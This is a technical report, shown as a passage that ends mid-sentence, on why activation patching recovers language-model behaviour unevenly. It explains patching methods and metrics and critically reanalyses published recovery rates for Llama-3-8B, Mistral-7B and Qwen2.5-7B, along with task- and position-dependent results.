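# Why activation patching recovers model behaviour unevenly across architectures

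## What does activation patching do, and what counts as recovery?

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, tests which internal states of a neural network matter for a particular output. The experimenter runs a language model on one input and saves its internal states, then runs it on a slightly different input and replaces some of the new states with the saved ones. If the model then gives the same output as it did on the first input, the saved states carried enough information about the difference between the inputs to restore that output. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform.

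Activation patching can be used to diagnose failures. A model may solve a maths word problem but get it wrong when the characters' names are swapped. Copying states from the successful run into the failing one, a layer at a time, might show where the error arose. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried this in *Fragile Reasoning* on three models of about the same size. They recovered the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. Whether these results reflect a difference between the models themselves depends on what exactly the patch replaces and how the experimenter scores the result.

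Activation patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and measured how much of GPT-2's gender bias passed through them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to trace where a model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

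### The parts of a transformer

The models in this report are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a numbered position, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small, plain neural network), and each block reads the running vector, computes something, and adds its output back in. *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* traces to Anthropic the now common picture of the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. For current models, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026)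 gives the equations for layer $l$ at position $i$ as

$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, and Norm is a rescaling step. The attention term uses $h_{\le i}$, the residual stream at position $i$ and all earlier positions, while the MLP term uses only position $i$. Attention is therefore the only component that moves information between positions, and it moves it only forwards through the text. Each attention block consists of several attention heads that do this in parallel. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable as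 the next token.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The experimenter starts with a matched pair of inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", as the clean input and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", as the corrupted one. The two inputs should differ in only one respect, because patching finds only the parts of the model that handle whatever differs between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence finds the parts that track the language.

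The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens, so that position 7 in one corresponds to position 7 in the other. Researchers discard a fair amount of data to meet this requirement. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of drug names, kept only sets of prompts with identical token lengths and clean and corrupted probabilities more than 0.1 apart, which left 168 sets. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes whole types of corruption because they change the token count. The alternative is to match positions by a rule, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does by interpolating between the section markers of a fixed template.

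Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. This avoids the length problem but can change the result. When Zhang and Nanda restored the same group of attention heads in GPT-2 small, they got a logit-difference score of 1.04 (complete recovery) with replaced tokens and 0.49 with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike those that occurred in training, so patching in clean states no longer restores much of its behaviour.

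The experimenter runs the clean input and saves the model's internal states, then runs the corrupted input without intervening to get a baseline. Next, they run the corrupted input again, but replace the state at one chosen place, such as the output of layer 10 at the position of "Tower", with the saved clean state. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The experimenter reads the output, then repeats the patched run at layer 11.

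A saved residual stream state reflects the computation of every layer before it. If patching in the state after layer 15 brings back "Paris", layers 1 to 14 may have computed the answer and layer 15 may have just passed it along, so the recovery doesn't show that layer 15 contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which a neuron depends on an earlier attention head. Restoring the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because its clean value already reflects the head's clean output.

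### Choices that change the result

Two experiments called activation patching can have little in common. The largest difference is between a full-state patch, which replaces the whole residual stream at the chosen positions after one layer, and a component patch, which replaces only what one attention block, head or MLP block adds to it and leaves the rest of the stream corrupted. Meng and colleagues ran both on GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject's name. Corruption had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the full state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, while restoring MLP outputs over several neighbouring layers at once recovered at most 6.6, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Many recent studies also patch at several levels. For example, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches attention, MLP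 and residual stream separately at every layer of four model sizes.

Recovery depends at least as much on which token positions are restored. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description, and the corrupted input has the names swapped. Restoring the residual stream at the marker tokens has almost no effect before layer 13 (below 0.05 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery). Recovery passes 0.5 about three layers later and 0.9 by layer 19 on both sets of test items. Restoring the question tokens recovers nothing at any layer, while restoring markers, names and descriptions together recovers at least 0.86 at every layer. With the same model and items, recovery ranges from zero to nearly complete depending on which positions the experimenter picks.

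Researchers can also patch several adjacent layers at once, but this isn't equivalent to patching them one by one and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda tried both with MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that a window may stop corrupted information from leaking back in between the patched layers, or that its layers may together do something that none of them does alone. A recovery figure from a window should therefore not be compared directly with one from a single layer.

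The result also depends on the direction of patching. Copying clean states into the corrupted run, which this report calls restoration and much of the literature calls denoising, tests whether the patched states are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Copying corrupted states into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean states are necessary for the behaviour. Suppose the right answer needs two states, A and B, and both are corrupted. Restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and corrupting only one in a clean run does no damage. A state can therefore be essential even if restoring it alone recovers nothing. Unless otherwise stated, the recovery figures below come from restoration.

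### Graded scores and counts

The usual graded score starts from the difference between two logits, that of the correct answer and that of the wrong one. Write $s$ for this difference. Normalised recovery is then

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the clean score in full. Take some invented logits. In the clean run "Paris" gets 14 and "Rome" 10, so $s_{\text{clean}} = 4$. In the corrupted run "Paris" gets 9 and "Rome" 11, so $s_{\text{corrupted}} = -2$. After the patch "Paris" gets 11.5 and "Rome" 10.5, so $s_{\text{patched}} = 1$, and

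$$r = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.5.$$

Half of the lost ground has come back, and the model now prefers "Paris".

Studies of failures often use a count instead. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, for instance, put the clean state in at one layer and record what share of the failed examples now come out right, with a patch at all layers as the ceiling. Such a share is the recovery rate. It answers the question a user cares about, and it works for answers that are many tokens long, where there is no obvious pair of logits to compare. But it rounds every example to a yes or a no, and where the rounding happens differs from example to example. Here is the pair from above next to another, also invented:

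| | $s_{\text{clean}}$ | $s_{\text{corrupted}}$ | $s_{\text{patched}}$ | Normalised recovery | Answer after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | right |
| Pair B | 1 | −5 | −2 | 0.5 | wrong |

The patch did the same amount of work in both rows. With only two answers in play, the output flips once $s_{\text{patched}}$ rises above zero, which happens when

$$r > \frac{-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

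That is a third for pair A and five sixths for pair B. So a model that is right by a small margin on the clean inputs and wrong by a large margin on the corrupted ones needs far more restoration per rescued example. Two models could have the same graded recovery but very different recovery rates.

Graded scores can also show recovery when a patch has only damaged the model. If the damage leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, then $s_{\text{patched}} = 0$, and pair A gets a recovery of 0.33 even though the patch carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits, though they still trust the logit difference more than the other metrics. They advise against counts for exploratory work. When many components each contribute a little, a count may give most of them no credit and give full credit to whichever one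 happens to flip the answer.

### A patch that has to work

For one kind of patch the outcome is known before anyone runs the experiment. Look again at the two equations. The only things that go into layer $l+1$ are the residual-stream vectors that come out of layer $l$, one per position. The same holds for layer $l+2$ and so on up to the logits. So for any layer $l$ there is a fixed function $F_l$, which contains all the later layers, such that

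$$\text{logits} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, h_2^{(l)}, \ldots, h_T^{(l)}\big).$$

If we run the corrupted input but replace the residual stream after layer $l$ with its clean values at all $T$ positions, every input to $F_l$ is clean, so the logits are the clean logits. Recovery is therefore exactly 1 for any layer, however the model works inside. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* and call such a set of states a complete cut, since every path from the input to the output passes through it.

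So if a full-state patch fails to restore the clean next token, either the patch left some positions corrupted and these caused the failure, or the procedure is faulty (for example, the positions are misaligned or the code inserts the states at the wrong layer).

The argument holds only if the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding, because later layers also use position indices and a mask that limits which positions attention can read. It also requires a standard transformer, meaning one in which each layer reads only the output of the layer before it. Gemma-4-E4B is an exception because the last 18 of its 42 layers reuse keys and values (the vectors through which attention reads other positions) from earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) notes that, from layer 23 onward, later computation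 in this model ignores the residual stream at non-final positions. Patching all positions after layer 30 would therefore leave attention reading keys and values from the corrupted prompt.

The guarantee also covers only the first generated token. To write out a worked solution, a model runs all its layers again for each new token, and the layers up to the patched one still read the corrupted prompt. A full-state patch at layer 20 can therefore produce the clean first token but later tokens that depart from the clean output.

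Patching the embeddings at the positions where the two inputs differ guarantees full recovery. An embedding depends only on the token (and, in some models, its position), so the embeddings at all other positions already match. Once the changed ones are restored, the model computes exactly what it would have computed on the clean prompt, including every token it goes on to generate. A sweep that patches the changed positions layer by layer therefore starts with full recovery at the bottom of the network. Recovery can fall further up because attention copies information from the changed positions to later ones, and whatever it copied before the patched layer stays corrupted. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) shows this pattern for maths problems in Llama and two other models. Patching the whole question restores nearly everything in the early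 layers, but the effect collapses further up.

The result of patching is also certain after the last layer. Only the final position feeds the output there, so restoring that one vector gives full recovery. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this to test its code and gets the expected 1.000.

A patch whose result is certain cannot help locate anything. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* therefore patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because patching every position would be uninformative. Partial patches are informative, but they can produce less or more than the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz use a pair of film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching only one of the two words at layer 2 produces roughly half the shift that patching every position does. In Pythia-410m, patching both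 words at layers 14 and 15 produces about 120% of the full effect, so a mixture of clean and corrupted states can apparently push the answer further than the clean run does.

The cut property can also reverse the interpretation of a published result. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) appends either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to a query, then copies the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, layer by layer. The two inputs differ only in their last token. Because attention reads only backwards, all earlier positions hold identical states in both runs, so replacing the last position has the same effect as replacing every position. Recovery should then be 1 at every layer. StableLM-2 1.6B did recover uniformly at every layer (though above 1, which is inconsistent with this argument), and Marín excluded it as an artefact of the code. LLaMA-2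 13B and Mistral 7B showed no band of layers with consistent recovery, and Marín kept those results as interpretable and consistent with factual processing spread over many layers. But if the patches reached the last position, the LLaMA and Mistral results need explaining. Patches that missed it would have replaced states with identical copies, so recovery could only be zero.

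## How different are the recovery rates of Llama, Mistral and Qwen?

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han and colleagues paired each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, with a variant that has the same answer. In 341 variants they swapped the characters' names, and in the other 336 they changed the format of the numbers, as one might write "sixteen" for "16". They ran both versions through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model always output its most probable next token, so random sampling could not change its answers.

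### How often a rewording changed the answer

A flip is a pair on which the rewording changes the model's answer. Mistral flipped on 45.1% of the pairs, Llama on 33.5% and Qwen on 28.8%. New number formats caused more flips than new names. Mistral flipped on 63.1% of the number pairs and 27.3% of the name pairs. The breakdown of the later repair trial implies rates of about 43% on number pairs and 23% on name pairs for Llama, and about 40% and 18% for Qwen. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark that generates new versions of GSM8K problems from templates, also found models more sensitive to numbers than to names, but it changes the values of the numbers, so the arithmetic changes too.

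These rates are high for edits that leave the problem the same. After Labiosa and colleagues inserted stray characters, swapped letters and simulated keyboard slips, Llama-3-8B still solved 87 to 90% of the problems it had solved without the typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), the heaviest rate of typos lowered GSM8K accuracy from 76.9% to 58.1% for Llama and from 87.2% to 68.1% for Qwen, about 19 points each. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran the template benchmark on 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8.

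Part of the mismatch comes from what each study counts. A drop in accuracy reflects the problems the model newly gets wrong minus those it newly gets right. A count of changed answers includes both, and it can also include changes from one wrong answer to another.

I suspect... no such changes would matter if every flip started from a correct answer, but the Mistral figure makes that doubtful.

Labiosa and colleagues measured 59.6% accuracy on unaltered GSM8K problems for the slightly newer Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. If every flip on number pairs began with a right answer, the older Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems and then failed nearly all of them once the format changed. Unless these problems were unusually easy for it, some of its flips began with a wrong answer. Restoring the states from a run that went wrong should bring back the wrong answer, so such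 flips would lower Mistral's recovery rate regardless of how the model works internally. They can't explain Qwen's rate, because Qwen had the highest accuracy of the three on unaltered problems in the same measurements, 89.0%, and the lowest recovery.

### 43, 3 and 0 out of 60

Han and colleagues patched only the first 60 flips of each model to save computing time. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions near zero.

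| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered by patching | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Recovery rate | 71.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 95% interval | 59–82% | 2–14% | 0–6% |

The gap between Llama and the other two models is too wide to be sampling noise. The gap between Mistral and Qwen could be noise, since two models with the same underlying rate would produce a split at least as uneven as three to zero about a quarter of the time.

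The intervals treat the 60 flips as a random sample, but they are the first 60 in a file. Llama's 60 did contain more name swaps, the easier kind of rewording, but that doesn't explain the gap. The averages that Han and colleagues give for each kind fit a split of 23 name swaps and 37 number rewordings for Llama, 17 and 43 for Mistral, and 15 and 45 for Qwen. Even if patching recovered all 23 of Llama's name swaps, it must also have recovered at least 20 of its 37 number rewordings, compared with at most 3 of 43 for Mistral and none of 45 for Qwen.

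Two details of the procedure matter more, and Han and colleagues specify neither. One is whether they counted a failure as recovered if the patch worked at any single layer. Under that rule, each Llama failure had up to 32 chances to be recovered. A patch that succeeded by chance 4% of the time at each layer, independently of the others, would succeed at least once in 73% of failures. The real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Mistral had just as many layers and recovered three failures, so this rule would produce the observed gap only if Llama's wrong answers were easier to change than Mistral's.

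*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* copies the clean states position by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. So when a rewording changes the length of a problem, a single extra token near the start puts every later state in the wrong place.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a much smaller gap between model families on a different task. It studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. The experimenters patched between runs with a vector from the right prompt template and runs with one from the wrong template, and measured how much accuracy returned. Averaged over all cases and layers, recovery was 0.275 to 0.295 for the Llama models and 0.177 to 0.220 for the Mistral models. Llama's recovery was again higher, but by a factor of less than two, whereas Han and colleagues found a factor of 14. These averages aren't directly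 comparable with a count of rescued failures, and the experiment included no Qwen model. Still, the results suggest that a near-total failure of patching isn't a general property of Mistral models.

### Bottlenecks and redundant pathways

Han and colleagues attribute the gap to how the effect of a rewording spreads through the layers. They traced this effect with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped there. Among flipped pairs, the predictions for the original and the variant first diverged at layer 9.1 on average in Mistral, 13.0 in Llama and 17.2 in Qwen. In all three models, flipped pairs diverged earlier than stable ones.

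To measure what happens after that point, they compare the two predictions at each layer $l$:

$$\Delta_l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{orig}}^{(l)} \,\|\, p_{\text{pert}}^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}^{(l)}$ and $p_{\text{pert}}^{(l)}$ are the logit-lens probabilities for the original and the reworded problem. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) summarises how $\Delta_l$ changes from the first divergence layer onwards as a number between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the divergence keeps growing and near 0 when later layers correct it.

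| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CAI, flipped pairs | 0.548 | 0.616 | 0.500 |
| Mean CAI, stable pairs | 0.511 | 0.545 | 0.472 |
| AUC of the CAI | 0.593 | 0.679 | 0.560 |
| AUC of the first divergence layer | 0.540 | 0.579 | 0.605 |

The AUC is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen stable pair, so 0.5 is chance level. The index separates flips from stable pairs weakly in every model, and for Qwen the first divergence layer does better. A flip is a difference in the output, so the predictions at the last layers have to differ more for flips than for stable pairs, which guarantees some separation. In Mistral, the average divergence of flips was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the final layer.

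On Han and colleagues' account, the growing disturbance passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama, where a patch can interrupt it. In Mistral and Qwen it spreads through redundant pathways, so cleaning up one layer isn't enough. They turn this into three classes of failure, using the recovery rate from patching, $R_{\text{patch}}$, and the shares of failures rescued by removing an attention block or an MLP block, $R_{\text{attn}}$ and $R_{\text{mlp}}$:

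| Class | Condition | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | $R_{\text{patch}} > 0.5$ | Llama-3-8B |
| Distributed | $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{attn}} > R_{\text{mlp}}$ | Mistral-7B |
| Entangled | $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{mlp}} > R_{\text{attn}}$ | Qwen2.5-7B |

Each class contains exactly one model, so the scheme only relabels three results, and it has not been applied to a fourth model. A model with a recovery rate between 0.1 and 0.5 would belong to no class. The index doesn't match the classes either. Qwen's flips had the lowest average CAI and diverged latest, yet patching recovered none of them. If growing divergence made failures hard to patch, Qwen's should have been the easiest.

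Patching several layers at once would test most directly for redundant pathways, but Han and colleagues didn't do this. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and moving to joint patches when single layers have little effect, as in Mistral and Qwen. Redundant pathways can make a full-state patch fail only if the disturbance also travels through positions that the patch doesn't change. Marín got a similar null result for Mistral 7B, but warns that it doesn't establish distributed computation, because the effect may be localised in a way that the procedure fails to detect.

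### What happened when they removed a block

Han and colleagues also tried ablation, setting the output of one attention block or one MLP block to zero in the run on the reworded problem and checking whether this restored the right answer. They do state the rule for this test, which counts a failure as rescued if ablation works at one or more layers.

Removing a single MLP block rescued 46 of 60 failures in Llama, 21 in Mistral and 29 in Qwen. Removing an attention block rescued 27 in Mistral and 24 in Qwen. So removing one MLP block rescued roughly half of Qwen's failures, although restoring clean states had rescued none of them.

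Qwen's zero recovery rate looks odd next to its MLP results. On average, 2.15 of its 28 MLP blocks rescued a given failure, or about 129 successes in 1,680 attempts (7.7%). If Han and colleagues also patched the correct states into every layer, they made another 1,680 attempts without a single success. Even a patch with useless contents might correct a few answers by accident. Perhaps the patches changed too little to affect the answer, or disrupted the run so badly that the model could not answer correctly. Neither explanation would show that Qwen's failures are spread over many layers.

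Llama's results are hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. On average, removing any one of 5.78 attention blocks or 4.95 MLP blocks could rescue a given Llama failure, compared with 1.13 and 0.78 in Mistral. The supposedly localised failures had the most places where an intervention worked. A bottleneck could still produce this pattern if the disturbance passed through a chain of blocks that each depended on the one before, because removing any of them would stop it. But Llama's wrong answers may simply have been narrow misses that many kinds of intervention could correct.

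The second reading would also explain why restoring the correct states in Llama rescued no more failures (43) than deleting an MLP block did (46). A patch with random contents would help distinguish the two readings, but Han and colleagues report none. When Labiosa and colleagues ran that control on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, random patches rescued 20.5% of failures. They also ran an identity patch, which recovered 90% of failures in Llama-3-8B but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral, so their procedure worked less well on the two models where Han and colleagues found almost nothing.

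Ablation gives little support to the distinction between distributed and entangled failures. The distinction rests on how many failures were rescued by removing an attention block compared with removing an MLP block, which was 27 against 21 in Mistral and 24 against 29 in Qwen. Both removals used the same 60 failures. Qwen's difference of five is not significant at the usual 5% level, however much the two sets of rescued failures overlap. Mistral's difference of six is significant only if removing an attention block also rescued every failure that removing an MLP block did.

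### The repair trial

If the classes describe something real about the models, they should predict which failures are easy to repair. Han and colleagues tested this with two methods on all three models. Steering needs no training. It adds a fixed correction to the hidden states, equal to the average difference between the states for original and reworded problems. Layer fine-tuning retrains a few chosen layers and freezes the rest.

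| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Layer fine-tuning | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |

The researchers predicted this order, with localised failures the easiest to repair, and they take it as validation of the classes. But the only statistically clear result is that Llama's failures were easier to repair than Mistral's. Two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.004 for steering and 0.007 for fine-tuning between Llama and Mistral, about 0.09 and 0.15 between Llama and Qwen, and about 0.4 and 0.3 between Qwen and Mistral. The trial therefore doesn't establish that Llama's failures were easier to repair than Qwen's, even though patching had separated those two models by 72 percentage points.

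The fine-tuning result also depends on the kind of rewording. Fine-tuning repaired 18.2% of the failures from name swaps in Llama and 8.1% in Qwen. On number rewordings, which make up about two thirds of the flips in each model, the rates were close, at 7.6% in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. The treatments also differed between models. Han and colleagues retrained layers 3 to 5 in Llama, layers 0, 2 and 5 in Qwen, and layers 12, 14 and 27 in Mistral, and they steered Qwen at twice the strength they used for the others.

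Han and colleagues tried a third method, ROME, on Qwen. ROME was designed for editing facts and makes a small, targeted change to the weights of an MLP block. It scored −2 of 180, a net loss, and most of the edited samples produced malformed output. Han and colleagues conclude that entangled failures resist local edits to the weights. But they didn't run ROME on Llama or Mistral, so the result could equally mean that ROME works poorly on this kind of failure in any model.

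The ablation results give a rough baseline for the steering repairs. The chance that removing one random MLP block rescues a failure is about 15% in Llama, 8% in Qwen and 2% in Mistral, calculated by dividing the average number of rescuing blocks by the number of layers. Steering repaired 12% of failures in Llama, 7% in Qwen and 5% in Mistral. The ablation figures come from only 60 failures per model, but they put the models in the same order, and in Llama and Qwen steering did no better than removing a random block. The repair results therefore fit the idea that Llama's wrong answers are easier to change at least as well as they fit a bottleneck.

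## Why are some failures recovered and others not in the same model?

A recovery rate applies to a model on one task, and recovery in the same model can be complete on one task and absent on another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found differences this large across 12 short tasks, including forming plurals, naming capitals and translating English words into Spanish.

In this experiment, the experimenter adds a function vector to both runs before patching. The vector comes from the matching prompt template in the clean run and from a different template in the corrupted run. Each task has eight templates, and each template's vector is the average state at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average over 15 prompts without them. The patch swaps the residual stream between the two runs, one layer at a time, and the score is the share of patched outputs that are correct.

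The table compares the best score at any layer with the accuracy the matching vector gives without a patch, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: best patch | Llama: accuracy | Llama: best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Past tense | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Capital of a country | 0.98 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
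| English to Spanish | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| First letter of a word | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a sentiment | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Gemma performs about equally well on plurals and capitals, but patching recovers all of the plurals and none of the capitals. So a task's difficulty doesn't determine whether patching works on it.

Instruction-tuned Gemma averaged only 0.101 over all cases and layers, roughly a third of the Llama average, but reached a perfect score on three tasks. Together, these results mean that few layers work, so the effect of function vectors in Gemma is, if anything, concentrated. The study instead takes the low average as a sign that the effect is spread over many layers.

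These scores count every correct output, including any that were correct before the patch. In instruction-tuned Gemma, vectors from other templates gave about 73% correct answers on average without a patch, at the best layer and strength, so many "corrupted" runs may not have been failures. The scores for individual tasks are also all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each task used 15 prompts, although the paper gives 50. The paper also describes patching states from the corrupted run into the clean one, which would be noising, while the word "recovery" suggests the reverse. Despite these problems, the contrast between 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 15 is large enough to be worth explaining.

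Patching can restore the model's behaviour only under three conditions. The clean run has to contain the information that the corrupted run lacks, in a form that the later layers use. The patch has to cover the positions that carry this information. The error has to arise before the patched point, because the model computes everything after that point itself, including all the text it then generates. A failure that doesn't meet all three conditions will look unrecoverable even if a single small component causes it.

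### The clean run has to contain the answer

Reversing a sentiment is the simplest case in the table. Even with the matching vector, Gemma got only 20% right and Llama 14%. The clean run mostly lacked the answer, so patching had little to copy. The same goes for spelling words backwards, where accuracy with the matching vector ranged from 3% to 39% depending on the model, and patching recovered nothing in any of the three models tested.

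A state can also contain the answer in a form that the model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Sensitivity (d′) is 0 at chance, positive when a model rates the AI texts as more AI-like than the human ones, and negative when it rates the human texts as more AI-like. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, separated human from AI summaries of textbook chapters very well, with a median d′ of 3.70. On the same summaries, the answers of the base version of OLMo 2 7B scored −0.12. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations, its answers scored −0.50.

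If an experimenter uses the base model as the clean run and copies its states into the fine-tuned model, full restoration would bring the score back only to −0.12, which is still no better than guessing. A probe can detect who wrote the text, but the layers that produce the answer don't use that information correctly in either version. Copying a state may therefore not fix the answer, even when a probe can find the relevant information in it.

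### The patch has to cover the right positions

In one experiment from *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, three small models can either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or accept a score deduction to consult an expert. The models still consult on some questions when the deduction is so large that even a correct expert answer scores less than a wrong answer of their own. To find which internal states carry the influence of the stated terms, the researchers took two versions of a question with different terms, for example with and without a deduction, and copied a single residual-stream vector from one to the other after one layer. The vector came from either the last token of the number stating the deduction or the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its response.

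The researchers chose the layers beforehand using separate questions and subtracted the effect of a random change of the same size. Each of the 36 comparisons combined a model, a position, a change in the terms and one of two prompt settings. To pass, a patch had to shift the model's preference for consulting in the predicted direction, and the reverse patch had to shift it back. Eighteen passed. The researchers measured preference as the gap in log-probability between consulting and the best answer option, and even a small shift could pass if it was consistent across the 512 questions, so the result is not a 50% recovery rate.

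Introducing a cost changes the number in the prompt, and patching either the cost number or the response position reproduced the effect of this change in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Describing the same cost as a wait changes only the words around the number. Patching the response position reproduced the effect of this wording in all three models, but patching the cost number did not.

The direction of attention is a likely explanation. The state at the cost number can reflect only the words before it, and later positions can still attend to the unpatched states of the other reworded tokens. By the last token of the prompt, the model could have gathered information from all the wording. An experimenter who patched only the cost number would have missed an effect that a patch at another token reproduces. Success at the response position, however, is weak evidence of where the effect began, because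 a patch there becomes more certain to work the closer it is to the last layer. The researchers limited this problem somewhat by excluding the last tenth of the network.

Two models can also differ in which positions matter on the same task. Laubrock's authorship experiment is a good test of this because the base and fine-tuned versions of a model read the same prompt, so their token positions line up. The prompt gives an instruction, then the text, then the question. He replaced the residual stream at one of these groups of positions, at 12 layers. The table shows what happened when the fine-tuned models received states from their base versions.

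| Sensitivity (d′) on textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no patch | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, no patch | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base states at the text, lower layers | 0.10 to 0.26 (layers 4–12) | no transfer |
| Base states at the text, layer 14 and above | no transfer | no transfer |
| Base states after the text | 0.41 to 0.61 (layers 14–20) | −0.02 (layer 14) |

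At layers 4 to 12 in Apertus, the states at the text carried 30 to 64% of the difference between the two versions. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer. From layer 14 onwards in both models, the states after the text carried the difference instead of the states at the text.

Patching the text positions in the middle layers had no effect because later positions had already received information about the text from the unpatched lower layers. The missing effect therefore doesn't mean that the text had stopped mattering. Laubrock makes this point but leaves open why Apertus differs. Fine-tuning may have changed how its lower layers classify authorship, or only how they encode text in general.

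The contrast doesn't hold for OLMo 2 on every task, either. In a second experiment, Laubrock asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In all four models he traced, including OLMo 2, the states at the statement itself below the middle of the network contributed to this correction, though strongly in only one. Patching only the text positions in OLMo 2 would therefore recover part of what post-training changed on one judgment and none of it on the other.

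Even the order of the prompt matters. When Laubrock put the authorship question before the text, only the answer cue followed the text. Patching the states at this cue at layer 16 transferred the whole difference between the two versions in one of four cases and a little under half in the other three.

### The error has to arise before the patched point

Within one model, restoring every position after some layer guarantees the clean next token. Between two versions of a model it doesn't, because the recipient's own layers process the restored states. Keep $F_l$ for the layers after layer $l$, and write $h_{\text{base}}$ for the base model's states at all positions after that layer. Then

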